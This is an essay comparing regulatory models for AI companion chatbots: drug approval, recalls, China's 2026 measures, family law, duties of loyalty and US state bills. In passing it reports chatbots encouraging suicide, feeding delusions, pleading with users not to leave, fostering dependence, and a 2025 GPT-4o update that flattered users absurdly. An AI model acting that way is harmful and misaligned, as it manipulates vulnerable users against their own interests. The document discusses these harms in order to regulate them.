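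The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular group of patients, rather than requiring it to be harmless, so it approves cancer drugs with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. Requiring a prescription helps preserve that balance, because a doctor can refuse the drug to someone it would probably harm.

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. (Statisticians get this upper limit, at 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of participants.) In a companion service with 12 million users, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would mean 12,000 people harmed. Drug companies must therefore keep monitoring for harms after approval and report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days.

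These reports work best for unusual injuries and are poor at showing that a common one has become more common. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, but a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has one has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it, a difference that emerged only after 18 months. If companion chatbots make people lonelier, incident reports probably won't reveal it, because many people become lonelier without them.

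Drugs that people may abuse face further controls. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts them into five schedules according to their potential for abuse, whether American medicine accepts a use for them, and how much dependence they cause. Heroin is in Schedule I, so no American doctor may prescribe it. Oxycodone is another dangerous opioid, but it is in Schedule II because doctors use it as a painkiller, and patients need a new prescription each time. Diazepam (Valium) is in Schedule IV. Congress left alcohol and tobacco out of the Act. A drug's legal status therefore depends on its usefulness and history as well as its danger. Anyone who wanted to schedule chatbots would need an accepted view of what companion chatbots are good for.

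### Bernstein's proposal

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor, wants to regulate companion chatbots in much the same way. Bernstein divides their harms into three layers. The first comes from missing guardrails, such as when a chatbot encourages suicide, acts out sexual scenes with a child or feeds a user's delusions. The second comes from designs that keep people engaged through flattery and invented feelings. The third is the loss of social skills. Adolescents learn from disagreement and embarrassment among friends, and a companion that is always available and reassuring gives them no practice in handling either. Adults may gradually lose skills they already have.

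Much of the health argument concerns loneliness. Bernstein cites figures linking poor social connection to a 29% higher risk of heart disease and a 32% higher risk of stroke. Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 35 minutes a day with friends in person in 2024, down from roughly 150 minutes in 2003. These figures are good evidence that loneliness is a serious problem. They are weak evidence against chatbots, because time with friends had already fallen to about 40 minutes a day by 2020, before most young people had heard of companion apps.

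Existing laws mostly deal with one layer at a time. A crisis protocol addresses missing guardrails, and a ban on manipulative features addresses engagement. Bernstein thinks the third layer needs something broader, and that keeping minors away from companions altogether is the most complete protection. A duty of loyalty, which would require a company to put its users' interests ahead of its own, might also address the third layer. It would work more slowly than a ban on minors' use but could protect adults as well.

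Pre-market approval, the baseline in this scheme, would require a company to show that its companion stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Approval would not cover companions already on sale, so Bernstein regards recall as the most urgent tool. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in how people use their products, such as how many hours they spend with a companion. Schools that use AI tutors might have to report too. Bernstein answers the complaint about bureaucracy by pointing out that companies already collect these data for advertising and training.

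Bernstein describes bans for minors, such as the proposed federal GUARD Act, as recalls. The act would stop companies from offering minors a chatbot that simulates companionship. A company could redesign its chatbot and return, which Bernstein compares to drug approval, where more than a third of applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies and most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. A law that let minors use the chatbot with a parent's consent would not count as a recall, because some children would still use the unsafe product.

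Describing a ban as a recall is useful, but partly as presentation, and Bernstein says openly that the label should reduce resistance to bans. A recall normally follows a finding that a particular product is defective, whereas a ban for minors covers every companion of a certain kind, including any that nobody has examined. The ban is closer to a rule that no such product may reach children until somebody has shown that one is safe. That rule is defensible, but a legislature adopting it should admit that it shifts the burden of proof.

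Bernstein also argues that companies recall products voluntarily because a regulator could force them to. This describes medical devices well, but for most ordinary medicines the FDA can only request a recall. Manufacturers still regularly comply, for reasons that include lawsuits, bad publicity and the risk of losing approval. Chatbot companies already face lawsuits and bad publicity, but they have no approval to lose.

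### Why companions escape medical-device law

Under the American statute, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA judges that intention mainly by the company's claims, so the company can largely decide whether the law applies to its product. An app that promises to treat depression is a device, but one that promises a friend who is always there is not, even if half its users are depressed. In 2016 Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and the FDA generally leaves low-risk "wellness" products alone.

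Users can blur this line without the company's help. In January 2024 the BBC reported on a Character.AI character called "Psychologist", written by a user in New Zealand. It had received 78 million messages in just over a year, while the site reminded people that everything characters said was made up. A company that advertised the same character as a treatment would have needed the FDA's permission.

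The present rule can also put cautious companies at a disadvantage. The chatbot Woebot delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, using replies that its staff had written in advance. The company closed the app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General assistants continued to discuss users' depression without having to meet any of those requirements. A company that wants to escape regulation therefore has a good reason to avoid claiming that its chatbot helps anybody, or testing whether it does.

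The FDA has started to consider what it would ask of a generative AI therapist. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical prescription device, a language model that would talk to adults with depression as a therapist might. The committee then considered versions available without a prescription and versions for younger patients. The FDA warned in its briefing that such a system might invent information or miss signs of suicidal thoughts. It had not then authorised any generative AI device for mental health. In 2024 it had cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression, but Rejoyn gives patients fixed exercises and lessons.

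All of this concerns products sold as treatment. Bernstein would extend regulation to companions by judging software on how it affects people's health instead of what its maker intended. Regulators have widened their reach before, notably in 2013, when they began to treat software as a possible medical device even when it wasn't part of a machine such as an X-ray scanner. Bernstein concludes that the new approach would not require expanding the FDA's authority, but this seems doubtful. The 2013 change kept the test of intended use, which is in the statute, so Congress would probably have to amend the statute to replace that test.

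An impact test also needs a limit on which products it covers. Bernstein relies on evidence about social media and gaming to show that information technology can damage health. By that reasoning, a video game with enough obsessive players would need approval too. Some supporters would welcome this, but a legislature that wanted to regulate only AI companions would have to explain how they differ from products like games.

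### New Zealand and Britain on legal highs

Two governments have tried to write general rules for products people take for their effects on the mind. Both were responding to "legal highs", new recreational drugs whose makers could change the molecule faster than parliaments could ban each version.

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2013 allowed manufacturers to sell a recreational drug if they showed that it posed "no more than a low risk of harm". They did not have to show any medical benefit. Parliament passed the Act almost unanimously. Products already on sale could get interim approval while the authorities worked out the testing rules. In early 2014, about 40 products had interim approval, and the number of shops selling them had fallen from several thousand to fewer than 200.

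The bargain lasted ten months. With fewer shops, customers became more visible, and residents and local papers complained about queues of young people outside the shops. There were also reports of addiction and psychosis. In May 2014 Parliament cancelled every interim approval. It also barred makers from using animal tests to show that a product was safe, after a campaign by people who objected to harming animals for the sake of recreational drugs. Approval was still legally possible, but nobody could see how to begin human trials without animal data, and no product was approved in the following decade.

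Some users kept using synthetic cannabis, now bought from street dealers, and coroners provisionally linked at least 40 deaths to it in the year from June 2017. The compounds on the street by then were much stronger than many that the shops had sold, so closing the shops can't explain all the deaths. Still, the Act ended up as a prohibition, which few of the people who wrote it had wanted.

The interim approvals are especially relevant to chatbots because a legislature that introduced pre-market approval for companion chatbots would also have to decide what to do with products millions of people already use. Leaving them on sale would make each new scandal look like the regulator's fault, but if the legislature removed them before anyone had agreed on a test, there might never be one.

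Britain chose prohibition from the start. Its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 made it a crime to produce or supply any substance that affects a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Coffee and beer do that too, so the Act had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and ordinary food. The boundary was still uncertain. The government had meant to ban "poppers" (alkyl nitrites), but its scientific advisers said that these act on the brain only indirectly, and it accepted that the Act did not cover them. In 2017 two prosecutions for selling nitrous oxide collapsed because the gas is also a medicine, but the Court of Appeal later ruled that canisters sold for recreational use were not exempt.

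The Home Office's 2018 review found that the Act had largely ended open sale in shops, but that street dealers had taken over some of the trade and homeless people were still using synthetic cannabis. A similar law for software that affects a person's emotional state would need a longer list of exemptions, because it would otherwise cover most films and games and many emails.

### China's measures

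China has come closest to applying this model to AI companions. Its Interim Measures on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. Officials were partly concerned about children. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

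A provider must assess the safety of its service and file a report with the provincial internet regulator when it launches the service or adds a human-like feature to an existing one. It must do so again if new technology changes the service significantly, or once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The size thresholds are a sensible addition to the drug model, because a harm that affects one user in 100,000 would probably not appear in a small launch but would affect about ten people in a service with a million users.

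The full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that the resemblance to drug approval is weaker than it first looks.

| | New medicine in the United States | Human-like AI service in China |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before launch | Animal tests and human trials | The provider's own safety assessment |
| What it must cover | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use | Safeguards, training data, crisis response, users' ages and hours of use, complaints |
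| Who gives permission | The FDA | Nobody, though the regulator reviews reports once a year |
| Who controls access | Doctors and pharmacists, for prescription drugs | App stores, which must check the assessment and filing |
| After launch | Reports of serious and unexpected reactions | New assessments when the service grows or changes significantly |

The assessment mainly establishes that the provider has safeguards and knows who its users are. It does not have to show that users do better, or even no worse, than people without an AI companion. App stores come closest to being gatekeepers, because they must reject or remove apps that break the rules. Bernstein proposes enforcing rules the same way in the United States, because Apple and Google can block a foreign company's app that an American regulator could not otherwise reach.

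The rules on conduct are stricter. A provider may not offer minors a virtual partner or a virtual relative, and needs a guardian's consent to offer any other human-like service to a child under 14. Adults may still use both kinds of service, so the measures are a little like drug schedules, with tighter control of the uses that seem riskiest. If a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to hold the user. That would forbid the pleas and hints that De Freitas and colleagues recorded on American companion apps. Providers may not aim to replace social contact or induce dependence, and must remind users of the time every two hours.

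The final version dropped some of the draft's toughest requirements. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a draft that required a human staff member to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The final text instead requires the provider to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft also barred chatbots from imitating the relatives of elderly users. The final measures only require providers to guide older people and warn them of risks. They also encourage companies to expand into companionship for the elderly, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

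The fines are small. Regulators may fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $15,000) in serious cases or if it refuses to correct a violation. If the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the maximum is 200,000 yuan. One month's revenue from 4,000 Maoxiang subscriptions, at 25 yuan each, would cover the lower maximum. But other laws may impose heavier penalties, and regulators can order a service to close.

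Large companies evidently took the rules seriously. Tencent removed the companion feature from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed in July. Doubao gave users about 12 days' notice and Qwen about six, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

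The measures did not require these companies to abandon adult users. ByteDance kept Maoxiang open and invited Doubao's users to move their characters there. A company with a popular general assistant probably saw little reason to take on so many duties for a side feature. The measures thus led companies to remove companions from some of China's biggest assistants, but sent some of their users to an app that makes its money from companionship. A regulator may find such an app easier to supervise, but a user who was already spending too much time with a character may be no better off.

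It is too early to say whether the measures reduce harm, and much of the detail is still missing. When they took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that supporting standards and more detailed supervision had yet to follow, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), an Economic Information Daily article. A standard could define what counts as an emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing that would require any two of three criteria: the system is recognising the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. Under that test, an ordinary assistant could move in and out of regulation during a single conversation.

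Chinese scholars have also asked for something closer to the drug model. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures' definitions and call for risk testing in advance. They would also consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection, which would help a depressed 30-year-old who isn't covered by the protections for minors and the elderly.

### Where a chatbot differs from a tablet

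Two parts of drug regulation, incident reporting and long-term studies, carry over to chatbots without much trouble. A company could report a user's suicide or psychotic episode within 15 days, as drug makers do. Its records would often contain the whole conversation, while a doctor investigating a bad reaction to a pill rarely has such complete information. Reports would still miss slow and common harms, so a regulator would also need long-term studies comparing users with similar people who don't use companion chatbots.

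Recall is easier for software than for pills. Bernstein points to "over-the-air" recalls of cars, in which the manufacturer corrects a defect remotely. Tesla recalled about two million American cars this way in December 2023 to strengthen the safeguards on its driver-assistance system. OpenAI has done something similar with a chatbot, though no regulator was involved. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter people absurdly. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

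That episode gives less support to the case for approval before sale. OpenAI had tested the update before release, and the results looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. A regulator relying on the same results would probably have approved it too.

Drug approval also depends on the product sold being the same as the product tested. Every tablet of an approved medicine contains nearly the same amount of the same substance. By contrast, Doubao had more than 8 million custom characters by May 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), and each behaved differently with each user. A company could at best test the underlying model with a sample of characters, and some of the most dangerous characters might be ones that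 troubled users write for themselves.

The product also changes over time. Bernstein says that AI systems modify themselves by learning from the data they receive. A typical chatbot changes for each user as its stored memories accumulate, but the underlying model usually stays the same until the company replaces it. This makes the problem a little easier, because a regulator can require notice of a replacement. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future changes and then make those changes without applying again. But the maker has to state in the plan what will change and how it will test the changes, and replacing a companion's language model can alter its behaviour in ways the maker did not foresee.

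Approval based on the safety of individual replies would not protect users if safe replies can add up to a harmful relationship. Writing about China's rules in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, the legal scholar Chen Zihan (2026) argues that messages can all comply individually and still add up to emotional manipulation, so regulation has to cover the service's design and goals. Doctors manage a drug's cumulative effects by controlling the dose. The nearest equivalent for an AI companion is hours of use, but an hour spent rehearsing a job interview is hardly the same dose as an hour spent pretending that a dead parent is alive.

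The measure of benefit is the hardest part of the drug model to transfer to AI companions. Psychiatrists have used the same rating scale for depression since 1960, so a company testing an antidepressant knows more or less what it has to improve. People use companions because they are lonely or bored, or to flirt, and no single score covers all of this. Researchers would also struggle to keep participants from knowing which group they were in. In trials of MDMA for post-traumatic stress, most participants could tell whether they had taken the drug, which contributed to the FDA's decision in August 2024 to decline approval and ask for another trial.

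Bernstein avoids the question by leaving benefit out of the test. The three things a company would have to show all concern the absence of harm. This is stricter than the law for medicines, which lets a cancer drug's dangers be outweighed by its ability to prolong life. Under Bernstein's test, no benefit could outweigh the dangers of an AI companion. Yet Bernstein cites a study in which 3% of student users said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These are only self-reports, but a regulator weighing risk against benefit would have to consider them.

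### Taking a companion away

Any regime with recalls must account for people who depend on the product. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app, days after Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Many users said their companion had become cold or turned into somebody else. Volunteers who ran a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention services. Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found that users who felt their companion had lost its identity mourned it and valued the new version less. Within about two months, the company restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

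OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days because so many people protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to kill themselves. Some people said a regulator should have recalled the model.

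China's closures in July 2026 caused the same distress. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him without a chance to say goodbye. Sixth Tone interviewed a woman named Chen who had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to the conversations, which made it harder for her to move on. She was still overwhelmed by grief when the character disappeared, paid for a replacement on another platform, and said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

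Grief of this kind doesn't show that a companion was good for someone, since people also miss cigarettes when they quit. Bernstein treats the distress of Replika's users as a reason to act quickly, before more people become attached. That is reasonable where people haven't started, but it offers little to someone who already talks to a companion every night. Drug regulators have learned to be careful with people who already depend on a drug. In April 2019 the FDA warned that patients dependent on opioids had suffered severe withdrawal, and that some had killed themselves, after doctors stopped or sharply reduced their medicine. It told doctors to lower the dose gradually.

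A chatbot regulator could require something similar. China's measures require a provider to announce a closure in advance if it can, but set no minimum notice period. They also let users copy their chat histories, though a history is not enough to recreate a character on a different model. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. A fixed notice period and a final conversation would cost a company little. There would have to be an exception for companions that encourage users to harm themselves, since a regulator could hardly leave those running for another three months.

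Such a duty should also apply when no regulator has intervened. OpenAI retired GPT-4o for its own reasons, and companies change or shut down AI companions whenever they choose.

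## The case that none of the four models fits

People who lost their companions on Replika and Doubao described something close to bereavement, a reaction that slot machines and sleeping pills rarely provoke. Some legal scholars conclude that laws on advertising, gambling and drugs all start from the wrong premise. Other critics object mainly to the urgency, which they see as one more scare about new media, and they think most of the proposed rules would do more harm than good.

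### The argument from family law

The law professor Clare Huntington makes the scholars' case in *AI Companions and Family Law*. She argues that people use most software to get something done, but they become attached to an AI companion, and attachment makes them vulnerable. An insult from a partner hurts more than one from a stranger. The argument doesn't require the chatbot to feel anything, because the user is the one who becomes attached and gets hurt.

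Huntington draws on Harry Harlow's 1950s experiments, in which baby monkeys clung for fifteen hours a day to a dummy covered in soft cloth, even when a wire dummy supplied their milk. The cloth comforted the monkeys but did not give them what they needed, and they grew into abusive parents. Harlow's monkeys had no other mother, whereas most chatbot users also know other people. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how easily attachment forms than of how chatbots affect their users.

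The law intervenes in many relationships. American states license foster parents, regulate day-care centres and set standards for therapists. Someone who charges for therapy needs permission, but a friend who listens to someone's troubles doesn't, and Huntington would apply the same distinction to chatbots. A company selling a therapy chatbot would first need evidence that its method works, and would have to keep the chatbot out of romantic and sexual exchanges. This leaves the same gap as the FDA's test of intended use, because many people confide in chatbots that aren't marketed as therapy.

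Family law also intervenes when one person has power over another. This is why it has rules on child abuse, partner violence and elder abuse, and divorce rules that compensate a spouse who gave up earnings to raise children. Huntington argues that if the state stays out of an unequal relationship, it leaves the stronger party in charge. With an AI companion, the stronger party is the company. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, she said that users feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but "are in a relationship with a tech company".

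Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, came to a similar view after interviewing 20 long-term users recruited on Reddit. They argue that companion companies sell continued access to a relationship, while the users bear the consequences when a company changes it. The interviewees wanted neither prohibition nor deregulation.

Family law also treats breaking a child's bond with a parent as a harm in itself, so the authorities may remove a child only if the child faces an imminent risk of serious physical harm. Of the four older models, only drug law has anything similar, in its advice to reduce a dependent patient's dose gradually. A regulator who took this idea from family law would have to weigh the users' loss before ordering a companion off the market, and would need a stronger reason to withdraw one people already rely on than to block a new one.

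### What family law leaves alone

Family law does not regulate friendship, and many AI companions resemble friends more than spouses or parents. Huntington replies that she borrows its reasons and methods without claiming that a chatbot is a relative. She adds that family law has widened before. Rules on domestic violence once protected only spouses, and now cover people who live together or are dating.

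The law is also cautious about emotional harm between adults. Only about a third of American states treat emotional abuse by a partner as grounds for legal action, although survivors often call it worse than physical assault. Emotional abuse is hard to define and prove, since it usually happens in private, and much of it is speech. Some scholars fear that a wider definition of abuse would lead to more policing of poor families.

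Two of these difficulties are smaller when the abuser is a chatbot. The company usually has a record of every word, and the penalties would fall on companies instead of families. Defining the abuse is still difficult. Huntington's example is a character called "Possessive Boyfriend", whose behaviour matches the warning signs published by a domestic violence hotline. She would question whether a company should sell it to a 13-year-old, but accepts that an adult might choose it.

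Huntington suggests that warning labels and messages about crisis services may be enough for adults in general, while minors might need age limits and chatbots that seem less human. Her argument explains better than the children's advertising model why a lonely 50-year-old deserves protection. But family law respects adults' choices about whom to love, so her approach offers that person little more than a warning label.

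### How a duty of loyalty works

A duty of loyalty would give adults more protection. It comes from the law of fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and trustees who act for somebody who has to trust them. A lawyer may not represent both sides of a lawsuit or profit from a client's secrets, and in most American states may not begin a sexual relationship with a client. Clients can consent to some conflicts of interest once the lawyer has explained them. A court can order a lawyer who breaks the duty to repay fees or hand over the profit, sometimes even if the client lost nothing.

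Investment advisers have a similar duty. In 1963 the US Supreme Court decided a case against Capital Gains Research Bureau, an advisory firm that bought shares, recommended them to its clients and sold them when the price rose. The court held that the government could make the firm disclose this practice without proving that the firm meant to hurt its clients or that any of them had lost money.

The main attraction of a loyalty rule for chatbots is that the wrong lies in the conflict of interest. Nobody has to work out what a user would have done after three months of different conversations, which the EU's ban on manipulation requires. The rule also doesn't depend on a list of forbidden features that companies can design around. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards have argued for years that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they collect.

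### The North Carolina and Virginia bills

Lawmakers in North Carolina have tried more than once to apply the idea to chatbots. Senator Burgin introduced a first bill, S 624, in March 2025, and it was still in committee a year later, according to Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). A successor from May 2026, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), would forbid companies to design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. It would apply even to fairly small firms, covering any with annual revenue above $100,000 or more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States.

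The bill divides loyalty into seven narrower duties. A company would have to respond to emergencies, prevent emotional dependence, and identify the chatbot as artificial when that isn't apparent. It could not use the chatbot to influence people against their own interests. The other three duties would limit how the company collects personal information, uses it to personalise replies, and gives others access to it. The duty to prevent dependence would apply only to companies whose chatbots offer companionship, emotional support or long human-like conversation.

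A separate part of the bill resembles the drug model. Any chatbot that "deals substantially with health information" would need a licence, and its operator would have to demonstrate its effectiveness in controlled trials and compare it with human experts.

A February version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026) defines loyalty more narrowly. A company may not put its interests "in material conflict" with the user's, to the user's detriment. In particular, it may not design features that put engagement, revenue or retention ahead of users' well-being, or that encourage minors to hide their use from their parents. It must also try to notice when a user is becoming emotionally dependent and take reasonable steps to reduce the dependence.

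Virginia's bill covers only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, but it protects adults as well as children. The attorney general could seek up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and anyone harmed could sue. The legislature sent the bill and a similar one from the House to its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study instead of passing them.

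### What would a loyal chatbot do?

A user who can't sleep after a quarrel with her sister may want to keep talking to a chatbot at one in the morning. A chatbot loyal to her wishes would carry on, one loyal to her health might suggest going to bed, and one loyal to her long-term happiness might suggest ringing her sister. Lawyers rarely face this problem because the client decides the goals, and centuries of cases and professional rules cover most of the rest. North Carolina's bill defines best interests as "interests affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention". A judge could use that definition to identify which interests count, but not to decide what would serve them.

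The duties about dependence also raise problems. Virginia's bill lists distress at the prospect of losing the chatbot as a sign of dependence. Many contented users would show this sign, and so would a housebound widower whose main source of companionship is the chatbot. The company would then have to reduce his dependence, perhaps by making the chatbot less warm. When Replika made a similar change in 2023, its users felt betrayed.

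A company also has to watch its users closely to notice that they are becoming dependent. North Carolina's bill would require companies to remove identifying details from conversations before storing or analysing them. Because the bill allows pseudonyms, a company could still follow one person's habits over several months, but only by keeping the kind of intimate record that the privacy rules seem meant to prevent.

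Conflicts of interest are common. A lawyer who bills by the hour also profits from delay, but the client normally knows what result they hired the lawyer for and can complain to a professional body if the bill is unreasonable. Users of an AI companion have no such result to compare with the bill. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a related objection in 2019 to giving social media companies a duty of loyalty to users, because the companies' directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. A statute could put users first, but the company would still earn its income from their attention or subscriptions.

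Some cases would still be easy. A companion that uses a person's confession of loneliness to time a sales offer is disloyal on any definition, and so is one that recommends a secret sponsor's product. Courts could start with such cases and develop the law case by case, as they did for trustees. The duty would probably work best as a backstop to more specific rules, since a company bound only by the general duty would have to learn from lawsuits what it required.

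In its May 2025 commentary, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation called the language of North Carolina's first bill vague and noted that no case law defines it. The foundation warned that companies might respond to that uncertainty by making companions harder to use, for minors or for everybody, to avoid liability.

### Earlier alarms over new media

ITIF, whose funders include large technology companies, also doubts that the danger justifies such measures. In the August ITIF report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children. According to the May 2025 commentary, people had expressed similar fears about addiction to television, video games and social media.

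In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. The Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a code that restricted crime and horror comics for decades. When the historian Carol Tilley examined Wertham's papers in 2012, she found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

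These episodes are a good reason to distrust alarming claims that rest on a few cases, but a weaker reason to dismiss the next alarm, because each medium differs and some warnings about products, such as slot machines and cigarettes, turn out to be right. The psychologist Amy Orben, who described this cycle of panics in 2020, was just as critical of the research that follows, which starts almost from scratch with each technology and produces useful answers only after the technology is part of ordinary life.

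### Who pays for strict rules

Strict rules also take benefits away from some users. ITIF mentions people who need someone to talk to when friends and family are asleep, and people who want to try out a side of their personality they don't yet feel able to show in public. That could matter a great deal to a gay teenager in a hostile family. The New York State Office for the Aging gives companion devices to lonely older people, and Huntington reports that users have responded well. The programme began with 900 devices and now has $700,000 in the state budget. Most studies of such benefits are small and short, as JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) points out, and the same is true of most studies of harm.

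California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a reason of this kind when he vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, among other things. AP's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* quotes his concern that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. Connecticut has since adopted similar wording, and Newsom signed the more detailed Adam's Law the following year.

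Civil-liberties groups worry more about age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposed the federal GUARD Act partly because companies would have to verify the age of every user, including adults who want to ask about an illness or their sexuality without giving their name. Age checks also create a security risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers who had attacked one of its contractors might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor used to review disputes about age. Rules that require prompt deletion, like New York's, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

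Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. Parents would set it once on a child's device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Adults would not have to prove their age, and companies would collect no documents. But the flag would protect only children whose parents turn it on, and Huntington told Columbia Law School that many parents lack the technical knowledge to control AI companions. Parents also cannot find out for themselves which mental health apps are safe.

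Companies bear costs as well. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that Washington State's definition of a companion could cover an ordinary business that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty. Ambrose fears a patchwork of conflicting state laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found more agreement. All the companion laws that states enacted in the first half of 2026 require reminders that the user is talking to AI and a protocol for suicidal users, though they differ on details such as whether minors should see the reminder every hour or every three hours. A company could meet the strictest version everywhere at little cost, but that would work less well where laws differ on age checks.

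### Existing law and the Arizona veto

Opponents of new rules can also point to existing law. Fraud law covers companies that lie to get someone's money, and negligence law covers those that injure somebody by failing to take reasonable care. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots. These laws apply to new products without a legislature having to predict what the products will do, and the threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful before anyone is hurt. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from its chatbots, while several families were suing it. But California had enacted its first companion chatbot law two weeks earlier, so the decision can't be credited to existing law alone.

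None of these laws works well against slow harm. A widow might talk to almost nobody except a chatbot for two years. If the company has not lied to her or charged her more than she agreed to pay, and no doctor has diagnosed an injury, she probably has no claim, even if she would have been happier without the product. If a user dies, the family may have a strong case, but too late to help the user.

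Both houses of Arizona's legislature passed a fairly light bill to regulate chatbots, the Senate with no votes against. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, the bill would have required reminders that the chatbot is artificial, a protocol for suicidal users, and reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors. It would also have barred companies from giving known minors rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase their use, and from requiring a digital identity check for access unless federal law required one.

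Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed the bill on 19 June 2026 because it barred lawsuits by families, limited damages and restricted the state's ability to act. Only the attorney general could have sought penalties, set at $1,000 per violation and capped at $500,000 per operator. Families could not have used a violation to support a claim under another law.

Hobbs therefore objected that the bill was too weak, so her veto does not support the view that states are over-regulating. It also affects the argument from existing law, which is persuasive only if injured people can still use that law. A statute that imposes light duties and bars other claims could leave them worse off than no statute.

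### The cost of waiting

A legislature that waits for better evidence also takes a risk. JCOTS concluded from the history of social media that voluntary promises by companies had largely failed, and that a lack of public data had delayed action. By the time researchers had much to report, the platforms dominated the market. Bernstein warns that delay also gives more people time to become attached to a companion. If teenagers form habits of confiding in chatbots at 13, a rule passed when they are 20 won't undo them.

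Waiting to regulate is most useful if someone collects evidence in the meantime. JCOTS found no independent safety testing or incident reporting that would produce this evidence, because the companies hold most of the relevant data. It therefore recommended acting now against extreme harms, requiring companies to disclose more, and reviewing any law after it takes effect. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws of some kind, which will at least allow comparisons. A bad rule can also be hard to reverse, particularly if companies have already collected millions of identity documents to comply with it.

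### What the critics accept from the older models

Huntington says that family law does not show which form of regulation is best, and most of the tools she suggests are familiar. She would set age limits for some products, as in children's advertising, and require evidence before a company sells a therapy chatbot, as drug law does. Like supporters of the gambling model, she attributes overuse partly to design. She differs from supporters of all four models mainly in her reason for regulating, which is the power a company gains over someone who has become attached to its product.

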